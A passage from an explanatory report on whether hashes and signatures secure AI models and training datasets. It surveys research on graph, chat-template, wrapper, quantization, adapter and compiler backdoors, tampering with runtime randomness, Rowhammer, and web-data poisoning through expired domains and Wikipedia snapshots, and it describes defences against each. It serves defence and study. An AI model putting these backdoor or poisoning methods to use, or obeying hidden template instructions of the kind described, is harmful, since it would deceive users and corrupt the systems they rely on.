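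Nguyen and colleagues then examined how 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories used the models. They traced each model's name through the code and extracted the most common patterns. None of the patterns included a hash comparison or any other check of where the model came from. Their method kept at most 50 patterns per software library, so it would miss a precaution that only a few projects take, and it could not detect a check in a separate installation script. Even so, the result is good evidence that developers rarely verify a model when their code loads it.

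They also identified 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported danger. The danger came from deserialization in 533 of them. Of these, 272 used a loading function that offered no protective setting, and 261 omitted such a setting or turned it off. Sixteen of the remaining 20 cases were Keras calls that didn't mention safe mode, but omitting that setting isn't necessarily unsafe because it is on by default.

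The flagged models whose code Nguyen and colleagues studied all had problems of the kind scanners look for, mainly code that might run when the model is loaded or used. None was included because of a suspected backdoor. An attacker can also use the files shipped with a model to change its answers without running any forbidden function.

### Hidden operations in a model's graph

A model's computational graph specifies which operations the model applies to its inputs and in what order. ONNX, a format for moving models between different software, stores this graph with the weights. An ONNX graph can contain only mathematical and logical operations from a fixed set. Zhao and colleagues therefore found no way to make an ONNX file run arbitrary code, but those operations are enough to build a backdoor.

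Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, backdoored two small language models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B, without changing their existing weights. They added operations to each model's computational graph that recognise a trigger phrase and then shift the model's internal state away from refusing harmful requests. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Responses took 1.2% longer, about 5 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

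A digest of the whole file changes if even one operation is added to the model's graph, because the file includes the graph. Schulz and colleagues are therefore wrong about whole-file digests when they say that traditional checksums are "ineffective" against such changes because the changes affect the graph and not the learned parameters.

The claim does hold if the user compares only the weights. A user may do this by accident, because ONNX can keep a large model's weights in a separate file from the graph. The claim also holds in practice if the user has no digest from before the change, as when the attacker published the file. Elsewhere, Schulz and colleagues describe graph backdoors more accurately as "invisible to weight-based integrity checks".

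They first recommend that developers hash or sign the full graph, and they propose a public registry of graph hashes for trusted models. A separate graph hash would be useful when the weights have changed for a good reason, such as fine-tuning. Two fine-tuned versions of a model have different file digests, but the graphs should be identical if their makers exported them in the same way. Software that optimises a model for particular hardware also rewrites the graph, so a registry would need an entry for each optimised version, and a mismatch would not prove an attack.

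### Chat templates in repackaged files

A language model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show who wrote each part. A chat template is a small program that produces this text. It runs every time someone sends the model a message, and it can add different text depending on what the user wrote.

Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested attacks that alter a model's chat template but leave its weights untouched. Their altered templates gave the model a hidden instruction only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. They tried this on 18 models from seven families, using four programs for running models. With the trigger, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. When the hidden instruction was to include a web address of the attacker's choice, the models did so more than 80% of the time.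 Without the trigger, performance did not measurably change.

They also tested AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser, in 3,868 runs across two benchmarks. The altered templates could redirect the agents' use of tools, and none of the benchmarks' defences against injected instructions stopped them. Those defences look for suspicious text in what the model receives from users or tools, but the template adds its instruction to the trusted part of the prompt. A defender would have a better chance of finding the instruction by checking the complete prompt after the template has run, although it would appear there only if the trigger was also present.

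Publishers often distribute these templates inside GGUF files, which also hold the weights and tokenizer settings. The original developers usually release a model at full precision, and other people quantize it and upload the GGUF versions that many users run. An attacker can do the same but alter the template. Fogel and colleagues report that the altered files passed Hugging Face's automated scans. The added text took up fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds.

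As with graphs, comparing only the weights misses an altered template, but a user with a trusted digest for the whole GGUF file can detect any later change to its template. Such a digest can be hard to get. If the original developer never released a GGUF version, the only digest comes from the person who repackaged the file, and it will match whatever template that person included, even one tampered with before hashing.

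The user can still extract the template, which is readable text, and compare it with the one in the original developer's repository. The two should normally match, because quantization changes the weights and doesn't require changing the template. People who repackage models sometimes correct or extend the template, so someone needs to read any changed lines.

A hub could do this on a large scale. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates, according to Fogel and colleagues. A small team could review every template, keep a list of approved digests and look more closely at any file whose template isn't on it. An allowlist of complete texts would be much harder to get around than a list of function names because any change to a template changes its digest.

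Templates can also endanger the computer if the software runs them carelessly. In 2024, researchers reported that llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, allowed a template to execute arbitrary code. Isolating the template from the rest of the system prevents this, but the template can still give the model instructions because that is its normal function.

### Scripts and settings outside the signature

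Some of the files that shape a model's answers are separate from the model file, so even a digest of that whole file does not cover them. An application usually has a wrapper script, which prepares the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file with the wrapper's settings. Developers often copy both from a demonstration posted online.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, split an attack between two files, the wrapper and the metadata. The wrapper altered the model's answer only when its hidden marker matched values in the metadata, so an inspector who looked at one file would see only half of the mechanism. For safety, the alteration was usually a visible banner.

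The tests covered 15 language and image models, including four available only as online services. The attack worked on those too, because the wrapper runs on the application developer's side and acts after the model has answered. The banner appeared in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Benchmark scores barely changed, because the scoring software extracted the answer and ignored the added text. For example, accuracy on a test of film reviews fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The variety of models adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two files, not the model, determine whether an answer is altered.

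The attack requires a secret key to be present where the application runs, because the wrapper can't confirm the match without it. Someone who only copied the files would not have the key, and Arif and colleagues assume that the attacker has no other way into the victim's system. A simpler attack would not need the key but would be easier to spot in the files.

Arif and colleagues then considered a common arrangement in which the publisher signs the weights or the software package but not the wrapper or metadata. The altered answers still appeared in 73% to 82% of cases, which was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than without signing. Verifying a signature on the weights doesn't affect an unsigned wrapper, so the rate should not have changed. The researchers attribute rates below 100% to the way software displays, parses or filters the answers, but a signature does none of these things. With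 the drop unexplained, it would be unwise to conclude from it that partial signing offers partial protection.

Arif and colleagues argue that the attack is "prevented by construction" if the publisher signs the whole release, including the wrapper and metadata, and the user's software verifies the signature when the model runs. They infer this from the design and did not measure it, but the argument is sound as long as the publisher is honest and the user accepts no one else's signature.

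The following table shows what a user would find after someone altered the graph, the template or the wrapper. It assumes that the graph and template are in the same file as the weights.

| What the user compares | Altered graph | Altered template | Altered wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Match | Match | Match |
| Whole model file, with a digest from before the change | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
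| Every file in the release, with digests from before the change | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Every file in the release, with digests from after the change | Match | Match | Match |

Users who have recorded the commit hash of a revision they trust can make the third comparison without a signature. When they run "hf cache verify" against that revision, they should also treat extra files as errors, because an added script could matter as much as an altered one.

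Arif and colleagues propose a filter for applications whose wrappers may change after release. It hashes the wrapper each time the model runs and compares the result with a trusted digest. In their test, it blocked the altered wrapper and added less than 0.5% to the running time. To avoid false alarms, the filter first removes comments and simplifies the spacing, including indentation. This is risky in Python, where indentation determines which lines a condition applies to, so two scripts that behave differently could have the same digest. Hashing the exact file would be safer.

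## Can a verified model change after the check?

A verified model can change after the check because users often verify one file and then run something made from it. A company might download a spam filter, confirm its SHA-256 digest, test it, and then quantize it to fit on a cheaper server. It might add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises the model for a task, or compile the model into instructions for a particular processor. The server then loads the result into memory and runs it with software from other sources. If any of these steps changes what the filter does, the downloaded file still has the right digest.

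### How rounding can activate a backdoor

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. With a step of 0.1, the weights 0.46 and 0.54 both become 0.5. The weights 0.44 and 0.46 are closer together, but they become 0.4 and 0.5. Rounding can therefore erase or increase the difference between two weights.

Suppose the spam filter lets through an email containing "violet harbour" if one weight, a, exceeds another, b, by more than 0.05. (A real model would spread such a rule over many weights.)

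| Version of the filter | a | b | a − b | Email with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly backdoored | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 | Let through |
| Apparently clean | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.02 | Blocked |
| Either version, quantized | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Let through |

Both full-precision filters produce the same quantized filter. An attacker can publish the apparently clean one and wait for users to quantize it. Even a tester who knew the phrase and tried it on the published full-precision filter would see the email blocked.

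Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two full-precision models can share a quantized version and still behave differently. If the rounding step is s, a weight can lie anywhere within s/2 of its rounded value without affecting the quantized model. With a billion weights, an attacker has many ways to adjust the full-precision model so that it looks good, so testing that model can't show that the quantized one is safe.

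### Quantization attacks on published models

Early attacks of this kind worked only on simple rounding schemes, where an attacker can calculate in advance which weights will round to the same value. The most popular rounding methods for GGUF files instead search for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block of weights, so how one weight rounds depends on the others in its block.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed that the complexity of GGUF quantization does not prevent the attack. They tested three language models with nine GGUF formats and three kinds of harmful behaviour. They report that the quantized and full-precision models differed by 88.7 percentage points in writing insecure code, 85.0 in inserting content chosen by the attacker and 30.1 in refusing harmless requests. A single published model can target all nine formats at once.

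The attacker only has to publish a full-precision model. An honest volunteer may then quantize it and upload the result, as often happens with GGUF files. Rehashing doesn't detect the attack, because the full-precision file is unchanged and the volunteer's digest is correct for the quantized file.

An attacker may not know which quantization method the victim will use. To see how much this matters, Dardini and colleagues backdoored two English-to-Ukrainian translation models. After quantization, the models swapped friend and foe in military messages, for example by turning "enemy" into "ally". The table shows the share of these terms the models swapped when the attacker had prepared for the method the victim used.

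| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit (NF4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 0% | 56% | 82% |
| M2M100-1.2B | 0% | 83% | 85% |

In another experiment, attacks prepared for 8-bit quantization succeeded less often with 4-bit methods. For NLLB, the success rate fell from 84% to 46% with NF4 and to 5% with two other methods. For M2M100, it fell from 86% to about 6% with all three. Choosing a quantizer the attacker didn't expect can therefore stop an attack, but the NF4 result for NLLB shows that this isn't a reliable defense. The 8-bit success rate for NLLB was only 56% in the earlier experiment, compared with 84% in this one, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

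A second attack gave two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, a right-wing slant after quantization. An automatic classifier measured shifts of 0.22 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The slant almost disappeared when the victim used a quantization method the attacker had not prepared for.

These attacks made the models perform worse, which a careful user might notice. At full precision, the translation models lost 5 to 6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, and the language models lost 4 to 7 percentage points on a test of political and legal knowledge. The military messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swaps easier for the models to learn.

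### A trusted model with a malicious adapter

A company can avoid quantization attacks on the main model by getting it from a developer it trusts, but Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, found that a malicious adapter can still make the quantized model misbehave. Their adapters behave normally with the full-precision model and are triggered by the rounding errors caused by quantization. To train such an adapter, the attacker downloads the public main model and runs common quantization methods on it. The attacker doesn't need to alter the main model or the victim's quantization software, or to know which settings the victim will use.

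They tested this on three tasks, each with a different model and five 4-bit quantization methods.

| Task | Main model | Attacker's aim | Success at full precision | Success after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Llama-3.1-8B | Label unsafe content safe | 7.3% | 48–94% |
| Financial sentiment | Mistral-7B | Label negative text neutral | 1.3% | 94–100% |
| Choosing a software function | Qwen3-4B | Choose the wrong function | 0% | 88–98% |

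The 7.3% rate for content moderation would not arouse suspicion, because the original, harmless adapter made the same mistake just as often. Quantization activates each attack without a trigger phrase, and each attack applies to a whole class of inputs, such as financial news with a negative tone.

The attack also worked, though less reliably, in conditions the adapters had not been trained for. With new settings for three of the methods, the success rate ranged from 25% to almost 100%. With other 4-bit software, it was between 40% and 78%. With an 8-bit method, which rounds more finely, it was between 12% and 16%. Rehashing the main model and the adapter would still produce matching hashes, since neither file has changed.

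### Testing the exact version that will run

Li and colleagues recommend testing the same adapter twice, once with the full-precision model and once with the quantized model the company will use. The tester sorts labelled examples into groups, such as safe and unsafe content. For each group, the tester then calculates

H = (examples answered correctly before quantization and wrongly after it) / (all examples in the group)

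and rejects the adapter if H exceeds a chosen tolerance in any group. A comparison of overall accuracy could miss the attack, because quantization might correct some errors while causing others. In the moderation test, each group had 60 examples and the tolerance was 12.5%, so eight new errors in one group were enough for rejection.

The test rejected the malicious adapters 100% of the time in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and quantization method, and 99% of the time in the other. It rejected the harmless adapters 4% of the time in one combination, 1% in another and never in the rest. These rates come from repeated tests of one malicious and one harmless adapter per task, with a different batch of examples each time, so they show that the choice of examples made little difference, but not how the test would perform on adapters from other people.

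The tolerance for the other two tasks was 50%, which is very lenient. With one of the new quantization settings, the attack on function choice succeeded only 33% of the time, so the test would probably have accepted that adapter. A stricter tolerance would catch weaker attacks but reject more harmless adapters that quantization has made less accurate. Like any behavioural test, this one can detect an attack only if its examples include the inputs the attacker has targeted.

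If an adapter fails, a company may be able to repair it. Fine-tuning the adapter with the quantized model on at most 256 trusted examples per task reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.9% for moderation, 0.5% for financial sentiment and zero for function choice. Deleting the smallest 10% of the adapter's weights barely helped.

Quantization can hide the signals that backdoor detectors rely on, so these detectors need more care than behavioural tests. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested five detectors on image classifiers with an ordinary BadNets backdoor, which works at any precision. The detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to zero after 8-bit quantization, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The detectors were already poor at full precision, and the drop rests on very few cases, since 20% across five detectors and two datasets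 probably means two detections out of ten. Still, a user who has both versions should run the detectors on both and the behavioural tests on the version that will be used.

### Can anyone trace a quantized file to its source?

Testing is less urgent if a user can prove that a quantized file came from a particular full-precision model with no other changes. A signature on the original model does not prove this, because it covers different bytes. Whoever quantized the model can sign the new file, but they could also sign a tampered one.

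An outsider could instead quantize the original again and compare digests, as Cesarano and Monperrus propose. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) measured how often publishers disclose enough information to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no GGUF weights. For one file in each of the remaining 198, they looked for the full-precision weights, any calibration file (a record of which weights matter most on sample text), the version of the quantization software, and a description of the computer and compiler used to build it.

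| What publishers disclosed | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Everything needed for an exact rebuild | 0 of 198 |
| Full-precision weights and any calibration file | 148 of 198 (75%) |
| Version of the quantization software, on the model's page | 19 of 198 (10%) |
| Compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings of the build | 0 of 198 |

The first row has a zero partly because the GGUF file format has no standard field for the build environment. A user willing to guess the environment could still have rebuilt at least three of the files.

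Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, all by the same publisher. Using only the publisher's materials and settings, they reproduced one of the eight. After they added two missing details, they reproduced seven on an ordinary x86 processor and five on an ARM processor.

One missing detail was the precision of each part of the model. A file labelled "4-bit" may store some parts at 5, 6 or 8 bits, and the label doesn't show which. The other was whether the compiler had fused multiplication and addition into one operation. On a calculator that keeps two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 gives 0.1 if the product is first rounded to 1.7, but 0.09 if rounding happens only at the end. During quantization, a difference like this can make the software choose a different scale for a block of weights and store different numbers.

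In a separate test, switching off fused operations made two computers produce matching files for all four GGUF formats tested. With default settings, three of the four had differed. Quality barely changed, with perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rising from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the margin of error.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed all 186 entries of one file from the same text and model the publisher used, and none matched exactly. The typical difference was only 0.0055%, but using the recomputed file changed 141 of the quantized model's 335 blocks of data. Publishers therefore need to share the calibration file itself and its digest.

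When untampered rebuilds of a model can differ slightly, a mismatch no longer proves tampering, and an attacker can hide edits among the ordinary differences. Liu and Tsai tried to tell such edits from ordinary differences by the number and size of the changes. In a model with 1.1 billion 4-bit weights, a user who had to allow for several possible build environments could miss about two million randomly placed edits. A smaller, targeted set of edits made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" and stayed below every threshold.

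They want to make exact rebuilding normal. They have proposed that llama.cpp, which performs most GGUF quantization, switch off fused operations by default, though the change was still awaiting approval in September 2026. Whoever quantizes a model would sign a list of everything that went into the file, including the digests of the original weights and calibration file, the precision of each part and the build environment. Independent volunteers would repeat the process and publish their results in a public log, so most users could check a file without rebuilding it. There is a precedent in the Debian operating system, where automated tests can exactly reproduce over 96% of the software packages.

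Liu and Tsai recommend rebuilding the whole file. Rebuilding only a random sample of blocks takes less work but is likely to miss small changes. If an attacker has altered m of N blocks, a check of k random blocks has a probability of about 1 − e^(−km/N) of finding at least one altered block. In a file of a million blocks, checking 30,000 has a 95% chance of detecting the tampering if 100 blocks were altered, but a 3% chance if only one was.

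An exact rebuild catches someone who tampers with another person's model while quantizing it. It can't catch the attack that Egashira and colleagues demonstrated, because the original weights are malicious and honest quantization activates the backdoor, so the rebuild would match perfectly. Liu and Tsai tried the code for that attack on a model with half a billion parameters but couldn't get it to work. One preliminary attempt on a small model is weak evidence against the published results, but it suggests that the attack may take some skill to carry out. Users still need to test the quantized model, even when they know where every byte of it came from.

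### Malicious and honest compilers

A malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a model whose weights are clean. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated this in *ImpNet* using TVM, a widely used compiler for AI models. The backdoor worked on every triggered input and left the outputs on ordinary inputs unchanged. In one example, a text classifier flagged a violent passage as harmful but accepted the same passage once it contained the trigger, a pattern of invisible characters.

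The attacker needs control of the compiler or the compiled file, and Clifford and colleagues describe three ways to get it. The attacker could publish a model they have already compiled, offer a compiler or compilation service that users don't inspect, or contribute code to an existing compiler project, perhaps to support a new chip. The last option would depend on how carefully the project's maintainers review contributions.

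Rehashing the original weights would not detect tampering by the compiler. The compiled file has its own digest, but that helps only if the user can compare it with the digest of a file produced by a trusted compiler. The comparison requires the same compiler, version and settings, because different compilers, or different versions of one compiler, can produce different files from the same model even without tampering. A company that compiles its own models should therefore verify the compiler as carefully as the weights. Clifford and colleagues call for evidence of origin at every stage, including the hardware specification.

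A compiler that hasn't been tampered with can also activate a backdoor. Compilers speed up models by combining and reordering calculations. For example, a compiler may replace (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are mathematically equal, but their results can differ slightly on a computer because of rounding.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, first checked whether such differences matter in ordinary use. They compiled three image classifiers with three standard compilers, on two types of processor, and compared the results on 100 images each time. The numerical outputs always changed by less than a millionth, without changing any predicted labels. This explains why users trust compilers, though a test on 100 images can't rule out label changes on up to about 3% of inputs.

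They then prepared models in which these tiny differences activate a backdoor. Across six models, the trigger worked no better than chance before compilation and 100% of the time afterwards. On ordinary inputs, the original and compiled models always agreed. Four backdoor detectors found nothing in the uncompiled models. The attacker only has to publish the model, and a user who rehashes it after compilation will still get a matching hash.

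Switching compilers may not help, because the attack carried over to other combinations of compiler and hardware. Testing the compiled model is better, but ordinary test inputs won't contain the trigger. Detectors would also need to examine the compiled model, which can be difficult because compilation often removes information about its structure.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, including one with over 220 million downloads. In 31 of them, they found "natural triggers" that changed the model's prediction after compilation. They started with inputs for which the model's top two scores were nearly tied, so a tiny numerical change could reverse their order. This is much less serious than a backdoor that lets an attacker choose the answer for any input, but it shows that a compiled model can disagree with the original even when nobody has tampered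 with either.

### Tampering with the software that runs the model

An attacker can also leave the model alone and alter the software around it. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start with random numbers and gradually turn them into a picture that fits the user's prompt. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the source of these random numbers with one that the attacker controls, while the weights stayed bit-for-bit identical to the official release.

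Tests of the attack covered three versions of Stable Diffusion, with 100 trials each. When the user entered a prompt the attacker had anticipated, the model produced exactly the image the attacker had chosen. The similarity score was 1.00, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.2 to 0.4 between images from untampered software.

The attacker had much less control over the image when they had not anticipated the prompt. At the usual setting for how closely the image should follow the prompt, the similarity was 0.22, compared with 0.11 with genuine random numbers. The claim that the attack works whatever the prompt is therefore true only in the weaker sense that the attacker can influence the image, not determine it.

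The attacker must get code onto the computer that runs the model, for example through a malicious software package, a doctored container image or a script in a model repository. Someone with that much access could simply replace the finished image or steal data. Rehashing the weights would not detect the altered function, but rehashing the installed software could, if the user has a digest from a clean copy.

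You et al. call the attack "inherently undetectable", but their argument covers only checks of the weights, the prompts and the images, and they did not test a check of the software. The attack also has an obvious symptom. Users normally get a different picture each time they repeat a prompt, but in one of the paper's examples three runs gave identical pictures of a cat. A company could test for this by repeating a few prompts without fixing the random numbers, although this could miss an attack that targets only one specific prompt.

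The proposed defence is a hardware device that generates random numbers from quantum effects and feeds them directly to the model. This returned the similarity to normal levels in all the main tests because the numbers no longer passed through the altered function. An attacker who can replace that function could presumably also alter the code that reads the device, so verifying the software is cheaper and more general.

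### Changes to weights in memory

Someone might also replace the model file on disk after the check but before the program loads it. Rehashing the file would catch this, and a program can avoid the problem by hashing the same bytes it loads.

Once the weights are in memory, an attacker can change them without touching the file. Clifford and colleagues describe earlier research in which an attacker with some control over the operating system could insert a backdoor this way. Other attacks flip individual bits. On some memory chips, a program that accesses the same rows very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change, an effect known as Rowhammer. An attacker using Rowhammer needs to run a program on the same machine but doesn't need to control the operating system.

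Flipping a single bit can greatly change a weight. In the usual 8-bit format for whole numbers, 3 is 00000011. Flipping the last bit gives 2, but flipping the first gives −125. If each unit represents 0.01, the weight goes from 0.03 to −1.25. Liu and Tsai cite research in which flipping a few well-chosen bits was enough for an attack.

Rehashing the stored file can't reveal changes to the weights in memory. The defender has to hash those weights while the model is running, as Tyukin and colleagues recommended for detecting their stealth attacks. Software often rearranges or converts weights as it loads them, so their digest may not match the one published for the file. The defender can instead load a verified file, immediately hash the weights in memory and use that digest as the reference for later checks.

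A program that hashes 100 megabytes per second takes 50 seconds to check a 5-gigabyte model, and an attacker who changes a weight and restores it between two passes would go undetected. Verification at hardware speed could shorten that interval. Memory with built-in error correction repairs most single flipped bits, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. An attacker who controls the operating system could also falsify the result of the check, so the checking program should run on separate hardware or in a protected area that the operating system can't alter.

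## Do hashes protect shared datasets?

A hash protects a shared dataset if the data arrives as files and nobody tampered with them before someone computed the reference digest. Many of the largest image datasets arrive instead as a list of web addresses, and a digest of the list doesn't cover the images. Even a digest of every image or document can't show that the data was harmless when the maintainer collected it.

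### Files and lists of addresses

A company that downloads its spam collection as a single archive can check it the same way it would check a model. Lohn (2021) found in *Poison in the Well* that machine-learning libraries generally didn't do this for their users, and those that did often used MD5. He warned that even with an MD5 check, a third party on the network could swap a good file for a bad one. This swap is feasible only for an attacker who made both files, as with the colliding CIFAR-10 archives.

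LAION-5B's maintainers, by contrast, publish only a list of image web addresses with captions, because the images would fill several hundred terabytes and distributing them could also raise copyright and privacy problems. Each user runs a program that fetches the images from the websites that host them.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the maintainer and the user may receive different images from the same address. The user gets whatever the website sends on the day of the download, perhaps years after the maintainer visited it. If someone has replaced a picture of a dog in the meantime, the list still matches its digest and the caption is still "dog".

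### Buying control of the images

An attacker can change a website's images without breaking into the site. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then register them. The new owner decides what the old image addresses return.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two places on two dates in 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on them.

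| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
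| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones aren't safe either. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Collecting the image URLs had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains to expire.

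Even shares this small may be enough for an attack. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. To test a much smaller number, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of the dataset, left the captions unchanged and trained a model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted in 60% of attempts. Attacks intended to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

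The attack affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domain. To find out how many people do this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error for every image and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack. In CC-3M, they found one domain that had a new owner and different images, but the owner was a speculator whose site returned advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M, although they closely examined only a few thousand of its 5.6 million domains.

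### Edits timed for a snapshot

Other datasets start from a periodic copy, or snapshot, of a whole website. Wikipedia publishes its snapshots as files, so users can compare digests. But anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, and if a snapshot captures a malicious edit before a volunteer undoes it, the edit stays in that file permanently. The tampering happens before hashing, so the digest is correct for the file with the edit in it.

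Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia copied its articles into snapshots in a predictable order, and they could usually estimate to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but about a third of corrections in the editing history took longer than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

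They made no edits to test this, and they think such high rates are unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals. Those measures would be less of an obstacle to someone altering only a few hundred articles.

Wikipedia could make its snapshots harder to tamper with by changing when it copies and releases articles. If it copied them in random order over 24 hours, and volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, about 90% of articles would be safe from an edit made at a random time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that volunteers undo 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so this delay would cut the number that survive by a factor of five. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged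 the problem, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the procedure.

### A digest for every image

For datasets shared as lists of web addresses, Carlini and colleagues propose that the maintainer record each image's SHA-256 digest next to its address when collecting the image. The user's software later downloads the image at that address and keeps it only if its digest matches the recorded one. Someone who has bought an expired domain can then make images disappear from the user's copy, but can't replace them.

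But this also rejects images that nobody has tampered with. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode pictures (save them in a different or more compressed form). A picture may look identical afterwards, but its bytes have changed, and so has its digest.

The researchers compared a 2018 copy of CC-3M with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same digest. A strict check would therefore have rejected 62% of the available images, presumably almost all of them harmless, and left the user with a third of the original dataset.

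A perceptual hash is designed to change little when an image changes little, so checking with one would keep more of the images. COYO-700M comes with perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the method is useful for recognising harmless changes but not for stopping attacks. Users of these datasets have to choose between losing much of the data and accepting a weaker check.

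By the time Carlini and colleagues revised their paper, six of the ten datasets came with SHA-256 digests of the images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three LAION collections from 2022. They also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check these digests. But three datasets released after the paper's first version (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no such digests.

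Publishing digests isn't enough if nobody checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig had digests but no official download program, and only one of the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset could verify the images. Digests can also cover the wrong data. One version of LAION-5B included hashes of the text of each image's address and caption, which stay the same when the image changes.

Protection also depends on when the digests were computed. The researchers say LAION-400M's original image files were not saved, so its digests presumably come from a later download. By their measure, 175 million of its images had already changed between November 2021 and April 2022. An image that an attacker had replaced before the later download would pass the check.

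### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Even if a maintainer avoids all these problems by distributing a text dataset as files with SHA-256 digests, an attacker can put harmful documents on the web before the maintainer collects and hashes them. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on more text.

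*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged this assumption. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean data and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

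The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The table shows how small a share of the training text those 250 documents were, assuming the standard amount of about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
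| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A maintainer is unlikely to find so few documents by reading a sample. If every document were as long as the average poisoned one, the largest model's training data would contain about 155 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about 1.9 million for a 95% chance. A program could search the whole collection for gibberish, but that would work only because this attack leaves something obvious to find.

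The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than the percentage in two other tests. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. The several hundred "violet harbour" emails in the spam-filter example might therefore be enough even in a collection a hundred times larger, though nobody has tested that case.

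Anthropic stresses that the 250-document result concerns simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. More complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in certain situations, might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns the model into an assistant. In the language-switching test, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for a much larger one.

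### Traits that spread through unrelated data

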